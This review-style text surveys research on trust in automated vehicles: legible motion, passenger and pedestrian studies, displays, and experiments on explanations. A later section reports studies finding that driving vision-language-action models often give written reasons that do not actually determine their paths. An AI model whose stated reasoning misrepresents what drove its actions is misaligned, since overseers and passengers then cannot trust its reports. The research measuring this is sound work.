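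Yielding to a pedestrian raises the same conflict. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 41 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed until it is that close, a pedestrian at the kerb can't tell from its motion at 60 metres whether it will yield. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) describes a defensive car that starts to slow very early to show that it will yield, even where it may have the right of way. This makes the car's intention legible to the pedestrian, but a passenger who knows that the car has priority would not expect it to slow for someone who is still on the pavement.

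Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The legible paths let people identify the goal sooner and more accurately, with an average score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct paths, though the effect was small. The direct path matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, they got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

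Exaggerating the movement helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility rose as the dot's path bent further from the direct route, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of the path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident of the goal and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. Other drivers might similarly think that a car is faulty if it swings far out before a turn.

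Some evidence suggests that clearer movement also raises trust in robots. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved ratings such as trust and comfort when people worked with a physical robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other robot studies in which legible motion increased trust, comfort and perceived safety. These results may not carry over fully to traffic, where speeds are higher and many people are not watching, including pedestrians distracted by their phones. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* found, as its title indicates, that distraction changes the effects of legible motion.

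### Measuring how predictable a trajectory is

The simplest measure is the distance between where the car was and where the observer expected it to be. If $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the car's positions at $n$ moments and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the expected ones, the typical gap is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{|q_1-r_1|^2 + |q_2-r_2|^2 + \dots + |q_n-r_n|^2}{n}}$$

$D$ compares positions at the same moments, so it captures unexpected braking as well as unexpected steering. But it can have the same value, half a metre, for a car that runs steadily half a metre left of centre and for one that weaves from half a metre left to half a metre right. Passengers would soon get used to the steady offset, but probably not to the weaving.

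A model of human driving can distinguish between the two cars, since many people drive slightly off centre and few weave. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for safety engineers based on such a model. (Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.) The model takes the scene and the car's movement so far and assigns a probability to each way the next few seconds could go. The surprise of what the car then does is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the model gives a 90% probability that a driver will stop at a yellow light, stopping has a surprise of 0.15 bits and driving on has a surprise of 3.3 bits.

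Raw surprise depends on how the engineers built the model, so Shinde and colleagues convert it to a tail probability. This is the share of trajectories drawn from the model that are at least as surprising as the car's. If only 20 in 1,000 are, the score is 0.02 and the car's behaviour was unusual by the standard of that model, though it may still have been right. Shinde and colleagues warn that data on human driving may include unsafe habits. If most drivers roll through a particular stop sign, a car that stops fully, as the law requires, will get a low score.

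Shinde and colleagues use "predictability" more broadly than Dragan, for how well road users can anticipate a vehicle before they have to commit themselves to a response. Road users first have to infer the intent and then judge whether the movement fits it, so they need both legible and predictable motion. One of the proposed tests is whether the true intent becomes clear in time:

$$t_{\text{clear}} \leq t_{\text{decision}} - t_{\text{response}}$$

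If a pedestrian has to decide within three seconds and needs one second to respond, they must be able to tell within two seconds what the car will do. This seems a more useful standard than the car's average distance from its expected path, because a car can stay close to that path and still leave the pedestrian too little time to respond.

They also count moments of high jerk, meaning a rapid change in acceleration, that have no observable or validated explanation. Braking hard for a pedestrian hidden from view does not count against the vehicle. This is a fair way to judge the driving but a poor guide to what people experience. The braking for the hidden child in Santa Monica would not be counted as a surprise, although it would certainly have surprised a passenger.

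### Why sound driving can look erratic

One reason correct driving can look wrong to passengers is that they can't see every hazard the vehicle responds to. Roof-mounted sensors may detect a hazard behind a parked car that blocks the passenger's view, and a vehicle in radio contact with others can respond to another vehicle that is still round the corner.

Replanning can also make a vehicle's movement hard to predict. Planning software recomputes the trajectory many times a second from fresh sensor data. Suppose that at a junction it scores going at 5.0 and waiting at 5.1, where lower is better, and that sensor noise shifts each score by up to 0.2 between calculations. The preferred option can then change several times in a second, and the car may edge forward, stop and edge forward again. Engineers can reduce this by making the software keep its current plan unless another is better by a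 set margin. The car then looks more decisive, but it is sometimes slower to drop a plan that has become slightly worse.

The software may also weigh risks differently from a human driver. Suppose it treats hitting a pedestrian as 10,000 times as bad as a one-second delay, and slowing beside a row of parked vans removes the risk but adds two seconds. It should then slow whenever the chance of someone stepping out is above 1 in 5,000. If it estimates that chance at 1 in 4,000 for one row of vans and 1 in 6,000 for the next, it will slow for the first and drive past the second at full speed. The two rows look the same to a passenger, and a driver who has passed thousands of vans without incident may not think about either risk.

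Engineers could make such a car easier to predict by having it slow for every row of vans or for none. Always slowing makes journeys longer, and never slowing is riskier. Neither would satisfy everyone, because people's expectations depend on what they think the machine can do, as they did with HERB.

### Passengers and driving style

Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style*, tested two competing sets of expectations. Forty-three employees of a car manufacturer, mainly from administrative jobs, rode in small driverless pods in a Coventry warehouse laid out like a town centre. The pods had no steering wheel or pedals, only an emergency-stop button, and staff supervised them remotely. Each person took four rides alone, each lasting about four minutes.

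For 22 participants, the pod drove like a human driver, slowing at every junction and creeping out as if to look. For the other 21, it behaved as if the pods were communicating with each other, either going through a junction without hesitating or stopping for another pod that was not yet in sight. The pods followed a script in both conditions.

After each ride, participants filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 12 to 84. Scores over the four rides averaged 63.0 for the human-like style and 66.8 for the machine-like one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trust rose in both groups, by about seven points between the first ride and the last.

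The result leaves open whether driving style makes a difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 2 points in favour of the human-like style to about 10 in favour of the machine-like style. A study would need roughly 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. The researchers had expected people to prefer human-like driving, but the study makes a large advantage for it unlikely, at least in these conditions. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* (2023) cites the study as evidence that people trust vehicles that drive more carefully, but the more cautious pod had the lower scores.

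The interviews help explain why neither style did better than the other. One passenger in the human-like pod thought it had to edge out so that its cameras could see round the corner, "just like us". Another in the same condition found the creeping unnecessary, reasoning that a vehicle with sensors facing every direction should detect at once whether the way was clear. A third could not understand how the pod had stopped for a vehicle it could not possibly have detected.

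The rise in trust is harder to interpret. The rides were uneventful, took place on a closed course and lasted about 16 minutes in total. Trust may have risen because people had learned how the pods behaved, or because they no longer felt nervous in an unfamiliar vehicle. The experiment does not show how a sudden, unexplained stop on the fifth ride would have affected trust.

A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden did find a difference between driving styles. *Trust in what* (Ekman, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 18 people aged 20 to 55 rode round a test track in a Volvo that they believed was driving itself. A test driver, whom the experimenters had introduced as a technician, was steering from the back seat with hidden controls. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz design. Every participant experienced a defensive and an aggressive style,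 and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven traffic situations.

In the defensive style the driver braked at 0.10 to 0.13 g (where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object), kept well away from other road users and moved across the lane early before a turn. In the aggressive style he braked at 0.17 to 0.32 g, passed closer to other road users and moved across the lane late. The median trust score was 6 for the defensive style and 5 for the aggressive one. The difference was significant for stopping at a red light, stopping at an automatic barrier and passing a cyclist. If style had no effect, three or more significant results in seven independent tests would occur less than one time in 200. The same people took part in all the tests, so the tests were not independent, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation.

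Predictability seems to have been part of the reason. According to Karlsson, Bligård and colleagues' (2017) report on the project, people generally trusted the defensive style more because it made clearer what the car was about to do, although they sometimes judged the aggressive style to be more effective. One participant called the defensive car "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid". In some situations, style hardly mattered. When participants drew curves of their trust over time, they marked overtaking as a low point about equally often for both styles, and one blamed the situation rather than the way the car overtook.

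The Chalmers experiment cannot show which part of the defensive style people trusted, because early positioning in the lane, a legible cue, always came with gentler braking and wider gaps. Varying only the positioning would be a better test of legibility. The order of the rides also affected scores in three of the situations. An experienced human was driving, so neither style included the hesitation that software can produce when it replans. The same group wrote about the experiment elsewhere, including in *Exploring automated vehicle driving styles as a source of trust information* and, for general readers, in SAFER's *Popular Science Summary A-0025 (HATRIC)*, so these publications should count as one piece of evidence.

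Passengers do not always want an automated vehicle to drive like a human. Oliveira and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people tended to feel uncomfortable when the vehicle did most of its braking in the first part of the manoeuvre, as human drivers do. Passengers also differ in the driving style they prefer. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023) put 48 people in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a moving platform, and matched the car's style to each person's stated preference. When a traffic light turned yellow, the car drove on for those who preferred an aggressive style and stopped for those who preferred a defensive one. Both manoeuvres were acceptable driving, but each would presumably have surprised someone in the other group. Each person experienced only the style they had chosen, so the experiment cannot show which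 style people trust more.

Feeling safe in a car and trusting it may depend on partly different aspects of how it drives. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, found signs that people felt safer when the car's trajectory had less jerk and when it took longer to overtake. Trust ratings also rose with overtaking time, but they rose with how far the trajectory deviated too, whereas one would expect them to fall if people simply trusted cars that keep to the usual path. A wider berth during overtaking might explain this. The analysis was exploratory, and according to the paper the pattern may be specific to the scenario.

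In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants experienced a calm and a dynamic driving style, with and without a pedestrian ahead. When the pedestrian was there, all of them could tell which style they were experiencing. One participant complained that hearing about the dynamic style beforehand had served as a warning. Surprise is hard to study because experimenters have to tell people enough to obtain their consent, and whatever they tell them makes the driving less unexpected. Software that reads facial expressions could not detect when participants felt unsafe, so researchers cannot yet use it in place of asking them.

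### Pedestrians at a crossing

Jayaraman and colleagues gave 30 people, 28 of them students, a virtual-reality headset and a treadmill that let them walk in any direction. The participants had to carry three numbered balls across a virtual street, which disguised the researchers' interest in how they crossed. The street had two lanes of driverless cars, all going the same way at 35 miles per hour. Every participant experienced all six combinations of three driving styles and a crossing with or without a traffic signal.

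The styles differed mainly in how soon a car responded to the pedestrian:

| Style | Distance at which the car responds | Time to cover it at full speed | Response to someone waiting to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 metres | 3.2 seconds | Slows to 4 metres per second |
| Normal | 30 metres | 1.9 seconds | Slows to 7 metres per second |
| Aggressive | 10 metres | 0.6 seconds | Does not slow |

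Participants trusted the cars less when they perceived the driving as more aggressive, and trusted them more at crossings with a signal. The signal also weakened the effect of aggressive driving, presumably because pedestrians expected a driverless car to obey a red light and so had less need to judge it by how it moved.

The main analysis used participants' ratings of how aggressive the cars were rather than the driving style the researchers had assigned. Jayaraman and colleagues defend this as a more accurate measure of what people perceived. But participants rated aggressiveness and trust together after each condition, so someone who already distrusted the cars may have rated them as more aggressive for that reason. The assigned styles did clearly change how aggressive the cars seemed, from an average of 2.67 for defensive driving to 4.24 for aggressive driving on the seven-point scale,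 so the direction of the result is plausible, but its size is less certain.

People who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them and spent more time jaywalking. They also looked less at approaching cars when the cars drove normally or aggressively. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, they waited longer before stepping out, perhaps because they felt less hurried. Walking speed was unrelated to trust. Some pedestrian behaviours therefore reflect trust better than others, much as with drivers.

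The simulated cars always stopped for anyone in their lane. Nobody told the participants this, but each of them made at least 36 crossings and could have noticed. They also could not have been hurt. Jayaraman and colleagues cite research by Deb and colleagues in which pedestrians reacted to virtual traffic much as they do to real traffic. That research supports using the method to compare driving styles, but it is weaker support for using the method to estimate how close people would let a real car come.

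Field experiments have used real cars with hidden drivers to study how pedestrians react. Jayaraman and colleagues summarise one by Fuest and colleagues in which the driver wore a car-seat costume so that the vehicle seemed empty. Pedestrians could generally tell from its movement whether it was going to stop. Rothenbücher and colleagues found that people who met such a car mostly crossed as usual and tolerated even aggressive driving.

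That last result does not necessarily contradict the virtual-reality study, because Rothenbücher and colleagues recorded whether people crossed, while Jayaraman and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the cars. Someone in a hurry may cross in front of a car they don't trust. People may also have believed that a car on a public street would not be allowed to hit them. However, Lagström and Lundgren found that people were warier of crossing in front of a car with no driver than in front of one with a driver.

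Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a car could use such findings to adjust pedestrians' trust as it drives. It would estimate trust from where people look and how long they wait, then drive defensively if trust was too low or aggressively if it was too high. Driving aggressively looks unwise because it leaves pedestrians less time to respond, and in this study people with high trust looked less and crossed closer. If the car overestimated a pedestrian's trust, it would also put someone who needed no warning at extra risk.

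### Movement and external displays

A vehicle's movement probably matters more than the lights, text, road projections and eye-like headlamps that engineers have tried as replacements for the driver's nod or wave. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study by Dey and Terken, who observed hundreds of encounters between pedestrians and ordinary vehicles and found that people seldom used explicit signals such as gestures, and that pedestrians relied mostly on how the vehicle moved. Shinde and colleagues, summarising research on external displays, also conclude that movement is the most consistent indicator of intent across settings. Jayaraman and colleagues add that manufacturers have no common standard for such displays, and that a street full of vehicles all showing messages might overload the people trying to read them.

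Defenders of displays can reply that people seldom need a gesture when a driver is visible, because they can see that someone is there and looking their way. A driverless car does not offer that reassurance. Pedestrians also cannot tell from a stationary car's movement whether it is about to pull away, because it isn't moving. And a car may slow for a junction, a pothole or a passenger's stop, which a pedestrian could mistake for yielding.

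The lane-change example supports this reply. The car could make its intent clear by drifting towards the line, but its passenger would not expect that movement. Switching on the indicator gives the driver behind the same information without changing the car's path. Indicators and brake lights are external displays too, and nobody proposes to remove them. They work because everyone has learned what they mean and because the movement that follows usually confirms them. Shinde and colleagues propose to check this by measuring how long before the movement the signal comes on and how often the two conflict.

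*TailCue* (2025) tested an unfamiliar display, a robotic tail modelled on an animal's that expressed emotions on behalf of a vehicle. How well people understood the tail depended on the emotion, with average ratings of 3.47 for happy and 3.01 for sad. Trust was lower when an automated car used the tail while changing lanes (2.89) than when a delivery robot used it to ask for help with a button (3.28). The study compared emotions and scenes, so these results do not show whether people trust a car more with a tail than without one.

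Displays can also mislead people about what other vehicles will do. In Jayaraman and colleagues' normal driving condition, when a pedestrian stepped into the near lane, the car in that lane stopped while a car in the far lane continued at 7 metres per second. An instruction to cross, displayed on the near car, would have been dangerous. Even if the display had shown only that the near car was stopping, a hurried pedestrian might have taken it as permission to walk into the far lane. Mahadevan and colleagues, cited by Oliveira and colleagues, regard movement as the key to safe interaction and suggest that other cues could reinforce it. Using a display to reinforce movement seems more defensible, provided the car has already begun to slow when the message appears.

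## Experiments on explanations and displays

A car's movement gives a passenger limited information, since stopping for a child the passenger can't see feels much like stopping for no reason. A screen, a projection on the windscreen or a spoken message could make the difference clear, provided the information is correct and the passenger takes it in.

### What a vehicle can disclose

| What the vehicle discloses | Example | What the person would otherwise not know |
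|---|---|---|
| What it has detected | An outline around a cyclist | Whether the car has registered what the person can see, or has found something the person can't |
| What it expects others to do | A line showing the cyclist turning left | Whether the car has understood the scene as well as detected what is in it |
| The path it plans | A line on the road ahead | What the car will do next |
| How sure it is | The line changing colour | When to watch more closely |
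| Why it acted | "Slowing for roadworks" | Whether it is likely to do the same elsewhere |

Displaying a car's planned path makes the car more predictable but doesn't explain its behavior. An owner whose car slows at the same bridge every morning already expects this and would learn nothing new from the path. If the car displayed the reason for slowing, the owner could learn what to expect at other bridges. Displaying the software's confidence is most useful to someone who can take over, since a robotaxi passenger who sees that it is low may worry but can do little about it.

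Displays don't show some failures. If the car has missed a pedestrian, a detection display draws no outline there, and the person has to notice that it is missing. Similarly, a confidence display gives warning only if the software's confidence drops before the software fails. Still, unlike a briefing before the drive, a display can change with the conditions.

### Raising trust or calibrating it

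Researchers often recommend displays as a way to calibrate trust but then measure only whether trust goes up, which is not enough. In an invented example, one car handles 98% of roundabouts and another handles 80%, and people with no display give both cars a trust score of 6 out of 10. Display A raises both scores to 8. Display B raises the better car's score to 8 and lowers the worse car's to 4. Average trust is 8 with display A and still 6 with display B, so researchers who looked only at averages would recommend A and conclude that B had no effect.

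A better test compares the gap in trust between the two cars with and without the display:

$$\text{gain} = (T_{\text{better}} - T_{\text{worse}})_{\text{with display}} - (T_{\text{better}} - T_{\text{worse}})_{\text{without display}}$$

The gain is 0 for display A and 4 for display B. The gain measures what Lee and See call resolution, which is only part of calibration, but it can be calculated without converting trust scores and failure rates into a common unit. The experiment must include driving of at least two different qualities, and most of the experiments on displays have used a car that always drives equally well.

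### Showing predicted and planned paths

*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments on drawing paths over the road, as a windscreen display might. In the first, 280 American participants each watched one of 13 versions of a two-minute video of a ride through a simulated city. Twelve versions showed the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other vehicles as a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without colour and with or without fading. Blue indicated certainty, red indicated uncertainty, and fading indicated growing uncertainty. The remaining version showed no paths.

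Trust, perceived safety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the versions. Workload was low, with averages between 3.09 and 3.93 on a 20-point scale. Participants understood the system somewhat less well when the paths faded, and one thought the double lines could be mistaken for headlights. According to the abstract, colour conveys uncertainty best, but the results section reports no clear winner, and the researchers chose a coloured line partly because earlier studies had used one. The colour also carried little information about the particular scene, because the software stretched the same blue-to-red gradient over each path. It could show drivers that the distant future is uncertain, but not whether one junction was harder than another.

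The second experiment used real prediction software and nearly seven minutes of real footage. The 238 participants each saw one of four versions: no paths, the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, or both. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 among those who saw the car's own path and 3.41 among those who did not, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This difference was significant, but a test across all four groups was not. Participants who saw the car's path also rated their understanding of the situation slightly higher (14.57 against 13.76), but neither their overall situation awareness (their grasp of what was around them and what would happen next) nor their mental workload differed. According to the abstract, showing other vehicles' paths improved perceived safety, but the difference was not significant in the results section.

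Showing people the predicted paths of other vehicles made the same driving look more competent. On seven-point scales, people who saw no paths rated the car 5.14 for steering and 4.88 for braking and accelerating, while those who saw only the predicted paths of other vehicles rated it 6.03 and 5.62. The driving was identical for both groups. The researchers had driven the car by hand while recording and calculated the paths afterwards.

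It did not do the same for the software's predictions. On a standard test set, the prediction network's forecasts were typically about 4 metres off after three seconds. Participants who saw its predictions could compare them with what the other vehicles then did, yet they rated the car's ability to predict no differently from participants who saw none. This suggests they learned little from the display about how well the software worked. Colley and colleagues measured the level of trust, not its calibration, which they say would require comparing systems of different capability.

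*Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust* (Ma, Morris and colleagues, 2021) also measured the level of trust. Thirty people sat in a stationary vehicle and watched ten videos of ordinary British driving projected in front of them. One group had no display. Another saw road signs and what the car had detected, such as a vehicle parked in the lane. A third group also saw what the car was about to do. The researchers had first checked that people could match the symbols to their meanings, so misread symbols are unlikely to explain the results.

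Trust was by far the highest in the group that saw the car's next action. The published test statistic is zero, so no score in either of the other groups exceeded any score in this one. Such a clean separation is unusual for questionnaire data, and each group had ten people, some of them recruited by other participants, so the experiment needs repeating. The direction of the result agrees with Colley and colleagues' finding about the planned path, and with an earlier experiment by Colley's group in which showing what the car had detected improved situation awareness but did not raise trust. People may care more about what the car will do than about what it has detected.

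### Showing uncertainty before a takeover

Helldin and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing calibration, because drivers in their experiment sometimes had to take over from the automation. Some drivers saw bars showing how certain the system was. Colley and colleagues report that these drivers took control more quickly and trusted the automation less, but Ma and colleagues report that these drivers trusted it more and were more likely to do other tasks.

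Both accounts may be partly right if Ma and colleagues treat secondary tasks as a sign of trust. Under the definitions used here, doing another task is reliance rather than trust. A driver could rate the system lower on trust and still look away more often, because the bars showed when to look back. That would be a good outcome, but it would look like a failure if judged by the trust score alone.

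Beller and colleagues, also in 2013, showed drivers a symbol with an uncertain expression when the automation was reaching its limits. Drivers who saw it took over with more time left before a collision and trusted the automation more. Uncertainty displays therefore do not consistently affect the level of trust, but in both experiments drivers responded sooner when they needed to take over. The quicker response is evidence that drivers adjusted their reliance to the automation's performance, at least at that moment. It does not show that they adjusted their trust, because the symbol may have worked only as an alarm.

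### What to explain, and when

Koo and colleagues compared spoken messages about how the car was acting, messages about why, and both together. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in that study drove most safely when they received both but preferred to hear only why. Koo's study measured attitudes and safe driving, not whether trust followed the car's performance.

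*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du et al., 2019) found that people in a driving simulator trusted the car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained afterwards. This study also measured the level of trust. An explanation given beforehand makes the action predictable as well as understandable, which may be why it works better. But the car has no time to explain first in the cases that startle people most, such as when it brakes as soon as it detects a child.

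A car could also explain too much. Hamid, Li and Liang (*When2Talk*, 2026) put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in a virtual-reality passenger seat and had them watch the road, use a phone on and off, or watch a video on the phone. In one condition the car spoke at every event. In the other it followed a fixed plan. It spoke at once about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and kept silent about roadworks, a mild slowdown and a pedestrian crossing in plain view of someone watching the road.

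Participants rated the selective car as much less of an interruption than the car that always spoke (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale). They also thought its choices more appropriate, but found its messages less useful on average (3.71 against 4.51), mainly because it conveyed nothing when it stayed silent. Small differences in these ratings deserve caution, because both cars gave the same emergency-vehicle message at the same moment, yet participants rated it about half a point more interruptive when it came from the selective car.

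Participants trusted the two cars' decisions about when to speak almost equally, with average ratings of 4.96 for the selective car and 4.95 for the talkative one. But those who had trusted automated vehicles before the experiment tended to give the selective car higher trust ratings, while those without that prior trust tended to prefer the talkative one (the correlation was 0.72). One participant complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." In 56 interviews by Wintersberger and colleagues, which Colley and colleagues cite, people likewise wanted less feedback in situations where they trusted the car more. Letting passengers choose how much the car says might therefore suit them, but those who overtrust the car would probably switch off the information that might correct them.

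Hamid and colleagues did not vary how well the car drove, so their results show how much people trusted it but not whether that trust was well calibrated. The results also do not apply directly to supervising drivers, who have to divide their attention between the message and the road and may already be hearing alerts from driver monitoring. Colley and colleagues' low workload scores are weak evidence about these drivers, because the participants were watching a video with nothing else to do. Designers have tried to reduce the attention that the information demands by changing where it appears. In an earlier virtual-reality study by Colley's group, markings placed over the scene required less mental effort than the same information on a tablet. Kunze and colleagues used a light strip and a vibrating seat, which let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

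### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when a car drives well but explains its actions incorrectly. They showed 232 people, with an average age of 23.6, short videos of simulated driving in which an explanation appeared on the dashboard and a synthetic voice read it out. Each participant saw nine scenes, each with three different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation gave the correct action and reason. Another correctly said that the car was braking, but gave a cyclist as the reason. The third said that the car was merging right because of a cyclist, so both the action and the reason were wrong.

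| Average rating (0 to 10) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People preferred relying on the car to taking control in about 37% of answers when its explanations were accurate, but in only 24% and 16% in the two versions with inaccurate explanations. Confidence in the driving also dropped, although the car drove identically in all three versions. It dropped further when the announced action would have caused a crash if carried out.

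These are again levels of trust. The drop in ratings of the driving may have been reasonable, although one could argue that participants became miscalibrated, since the driving never changed. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified the person, and software that makes such mistakes could drive badly in the next scene. This inference is sound if the explanations come from the same perception system that guides the driving, but if a separate program writes them, the mistake may have no bearing on the driving, and passengers cannot tell which kind of system their car has.

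The experiment probably overstates how strongly passengers would react in a real car. Participants saw the same scene three times, which made the errors conspicuous, and they only had to watch and listen. Someone reading in the back of a robotaxi might never notice that an explanation had misidentified a pedestrian as a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues on another kind of AI system, in which non-experts tended to overlook errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. The experiment also had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

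### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also describe the scene correctly but give the wrong reason for the car's action. For example, a car that slows at every crossing, whether or not anyone is there, might display "slowing for a pedestrian" when a pedestrian happens to be present. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. A passenger can check a planned path within seconds by seeing whether the car follows it, but cannot check a reason this way.

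The question has become pressing with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write a description of the scene or a chain of reasoning, and then produce a trajectory. Their written reasons seem to make end-to-end driving less opaque. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that is faithful. Writing out reasons may help a model drive better even if they are not a true account of its decision.

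Researchers can test faithfulness by training similar models with and without the reasoning. Song, Huai and colleagues did this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), using about 50,000 examples of real driving. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned paths, but removing the text that gave the car's speed, recent movement and route made a large difference. A model given that text, but no camera images or reasoning, planned at least as well as a model given everything. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not guide the plan.

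Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that comparing differently trained models cannot show whether a given model's path depends on what it has just written. They instead took four finished models, edited the reasoning partway through and let each model continue to a trajectory. "Nudge left" might become "nudge right", for instance, while the images stayed the same. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

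$$\text{effect of the changed meaning} = d(\text{path after edit},\ \text{original path}) - d(\text{path after paraphrase},\ \text{original path})$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between two paths. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras, which was 3.28 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chip company NVIDIA. Rewriting the decision moved that model's path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about 19% of the camera effect. This was the strongest response to changed meaning in any of the four models. Two others, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler (about 16% of the camera effect on average) than when they changed its meaning (about 3%). For these two, the presence of some text seems to matter more than its content. This is less surprising for ORION,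 because its planner receives an internal signal from the language model rather than the written words.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection of recorded drives. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Part of that result might come from the measurement, which used the side on which the path ended. If the stated direction is a nudge left round an obstacle on a road that bends right, the path can include the nudge and still end on the right.

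The two tests rank the models differently, so a developer who ran only one could judge either model trustworthy, depending on the test. AutoVLA's words usually match its path, but changing the words hardly changes the path, so the model may derive both from the same images without either depending on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to changes in its reasoning, but its stated direction poorly predicted where it went.

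Another approach is to change the scene. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed an object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and the new reasoning no longer mentioned it. This shows that the text responds to the images. But the new path did not always match the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same.

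*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene affected the car. For example, if the light is green, a pedestrian is waiting by the crossing and a van is parked at the roadside, the car proceeds because of the light. The pedestrian would matter only if they stepped out, and the van doesn't matter at all. The best model answered 70.6% of such questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models trained for driving scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built from. Accuracy on these questions was not significantly correlated with how well models predicted the right path when the scene changed. With so few models, though, only a fairly strong correlation (about 0.55 or more) would have been significant.

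All these tests show that a fluent explanation is not necessarily faithful, but they used research models and recorded scenes, so they do not show how faithful the explanations in any commercial robotaxi are. Commercial pressure may also make explanations less faithful. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, says that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, and that faster models may keep the improvement in driving without keeping the reasoning faithful.

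Whether training can fix this is uncertain. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that models chose different actions when made to reason about what would have happened otherwise, but their reasons were no more closely tied to the images. Foutter and colleagues had more success. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved its paths even where its reasoning had not improved. They then trained a second network to check whether a model's description, justification, decision and path were consistent with one another and with the images, and rewarded the driving model for consistency. Their measure of faithfulness rose by 4% compared with the best existing method, and the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare hazards that they had edited into or out of the images. They acknowledge that a model could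 still pass every consistency check without using its stated reasoning to work out its path.

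## Experiments on failures, risk and prior information

Most experiments on displays kept the quality of the driving constant. In other experiments, researchers have made the simulated car fail, made the drive seem more dangerous, or told people beforehand what the car could not do. Because these researchers control how well the car drives, they can judge whether people trust it too much or too little.

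### Rain, swerves and money at stake

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people aged 19 to 52 in a simulator with Level 3 automation and told them nothing about the system's limitations. Each person made three motorway drives of about 15 minutes and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked over an intercom how much the person trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

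In the first drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove steadily. In the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their pay depended on how the drive went, but paid everyone in full.

| Average per driver | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
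| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the car less and relied on it less, which Ebinger and colleagues consider an appropriate response to risk. Some reduction was right, but it is harder to judge how much was appropriate. The slight swerves were not dangerous in themselves, so the extra takeovers may have been unnecessary, though the drivers could not have known that.

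The experiment also introduced the rain, the swerves and the money together, so it cannot separate a response to danger from a response to worse driving. A driver who reacts only to swerves would keep watching the video through a storm until the car swerved. The low-risk drive always came first. The researchers argue that this order worked against their result, because trust usually grows with use, but a smooth first drive may also have made the second seem worse by contrast.

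### How trust fell and recovered

In the third drive, the car twice swerved right into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened in the first 10 kilometres of a 33-kilometre route for 20 drivers, and in the last 12 kilometres for the other 20. The researchers told all the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system.

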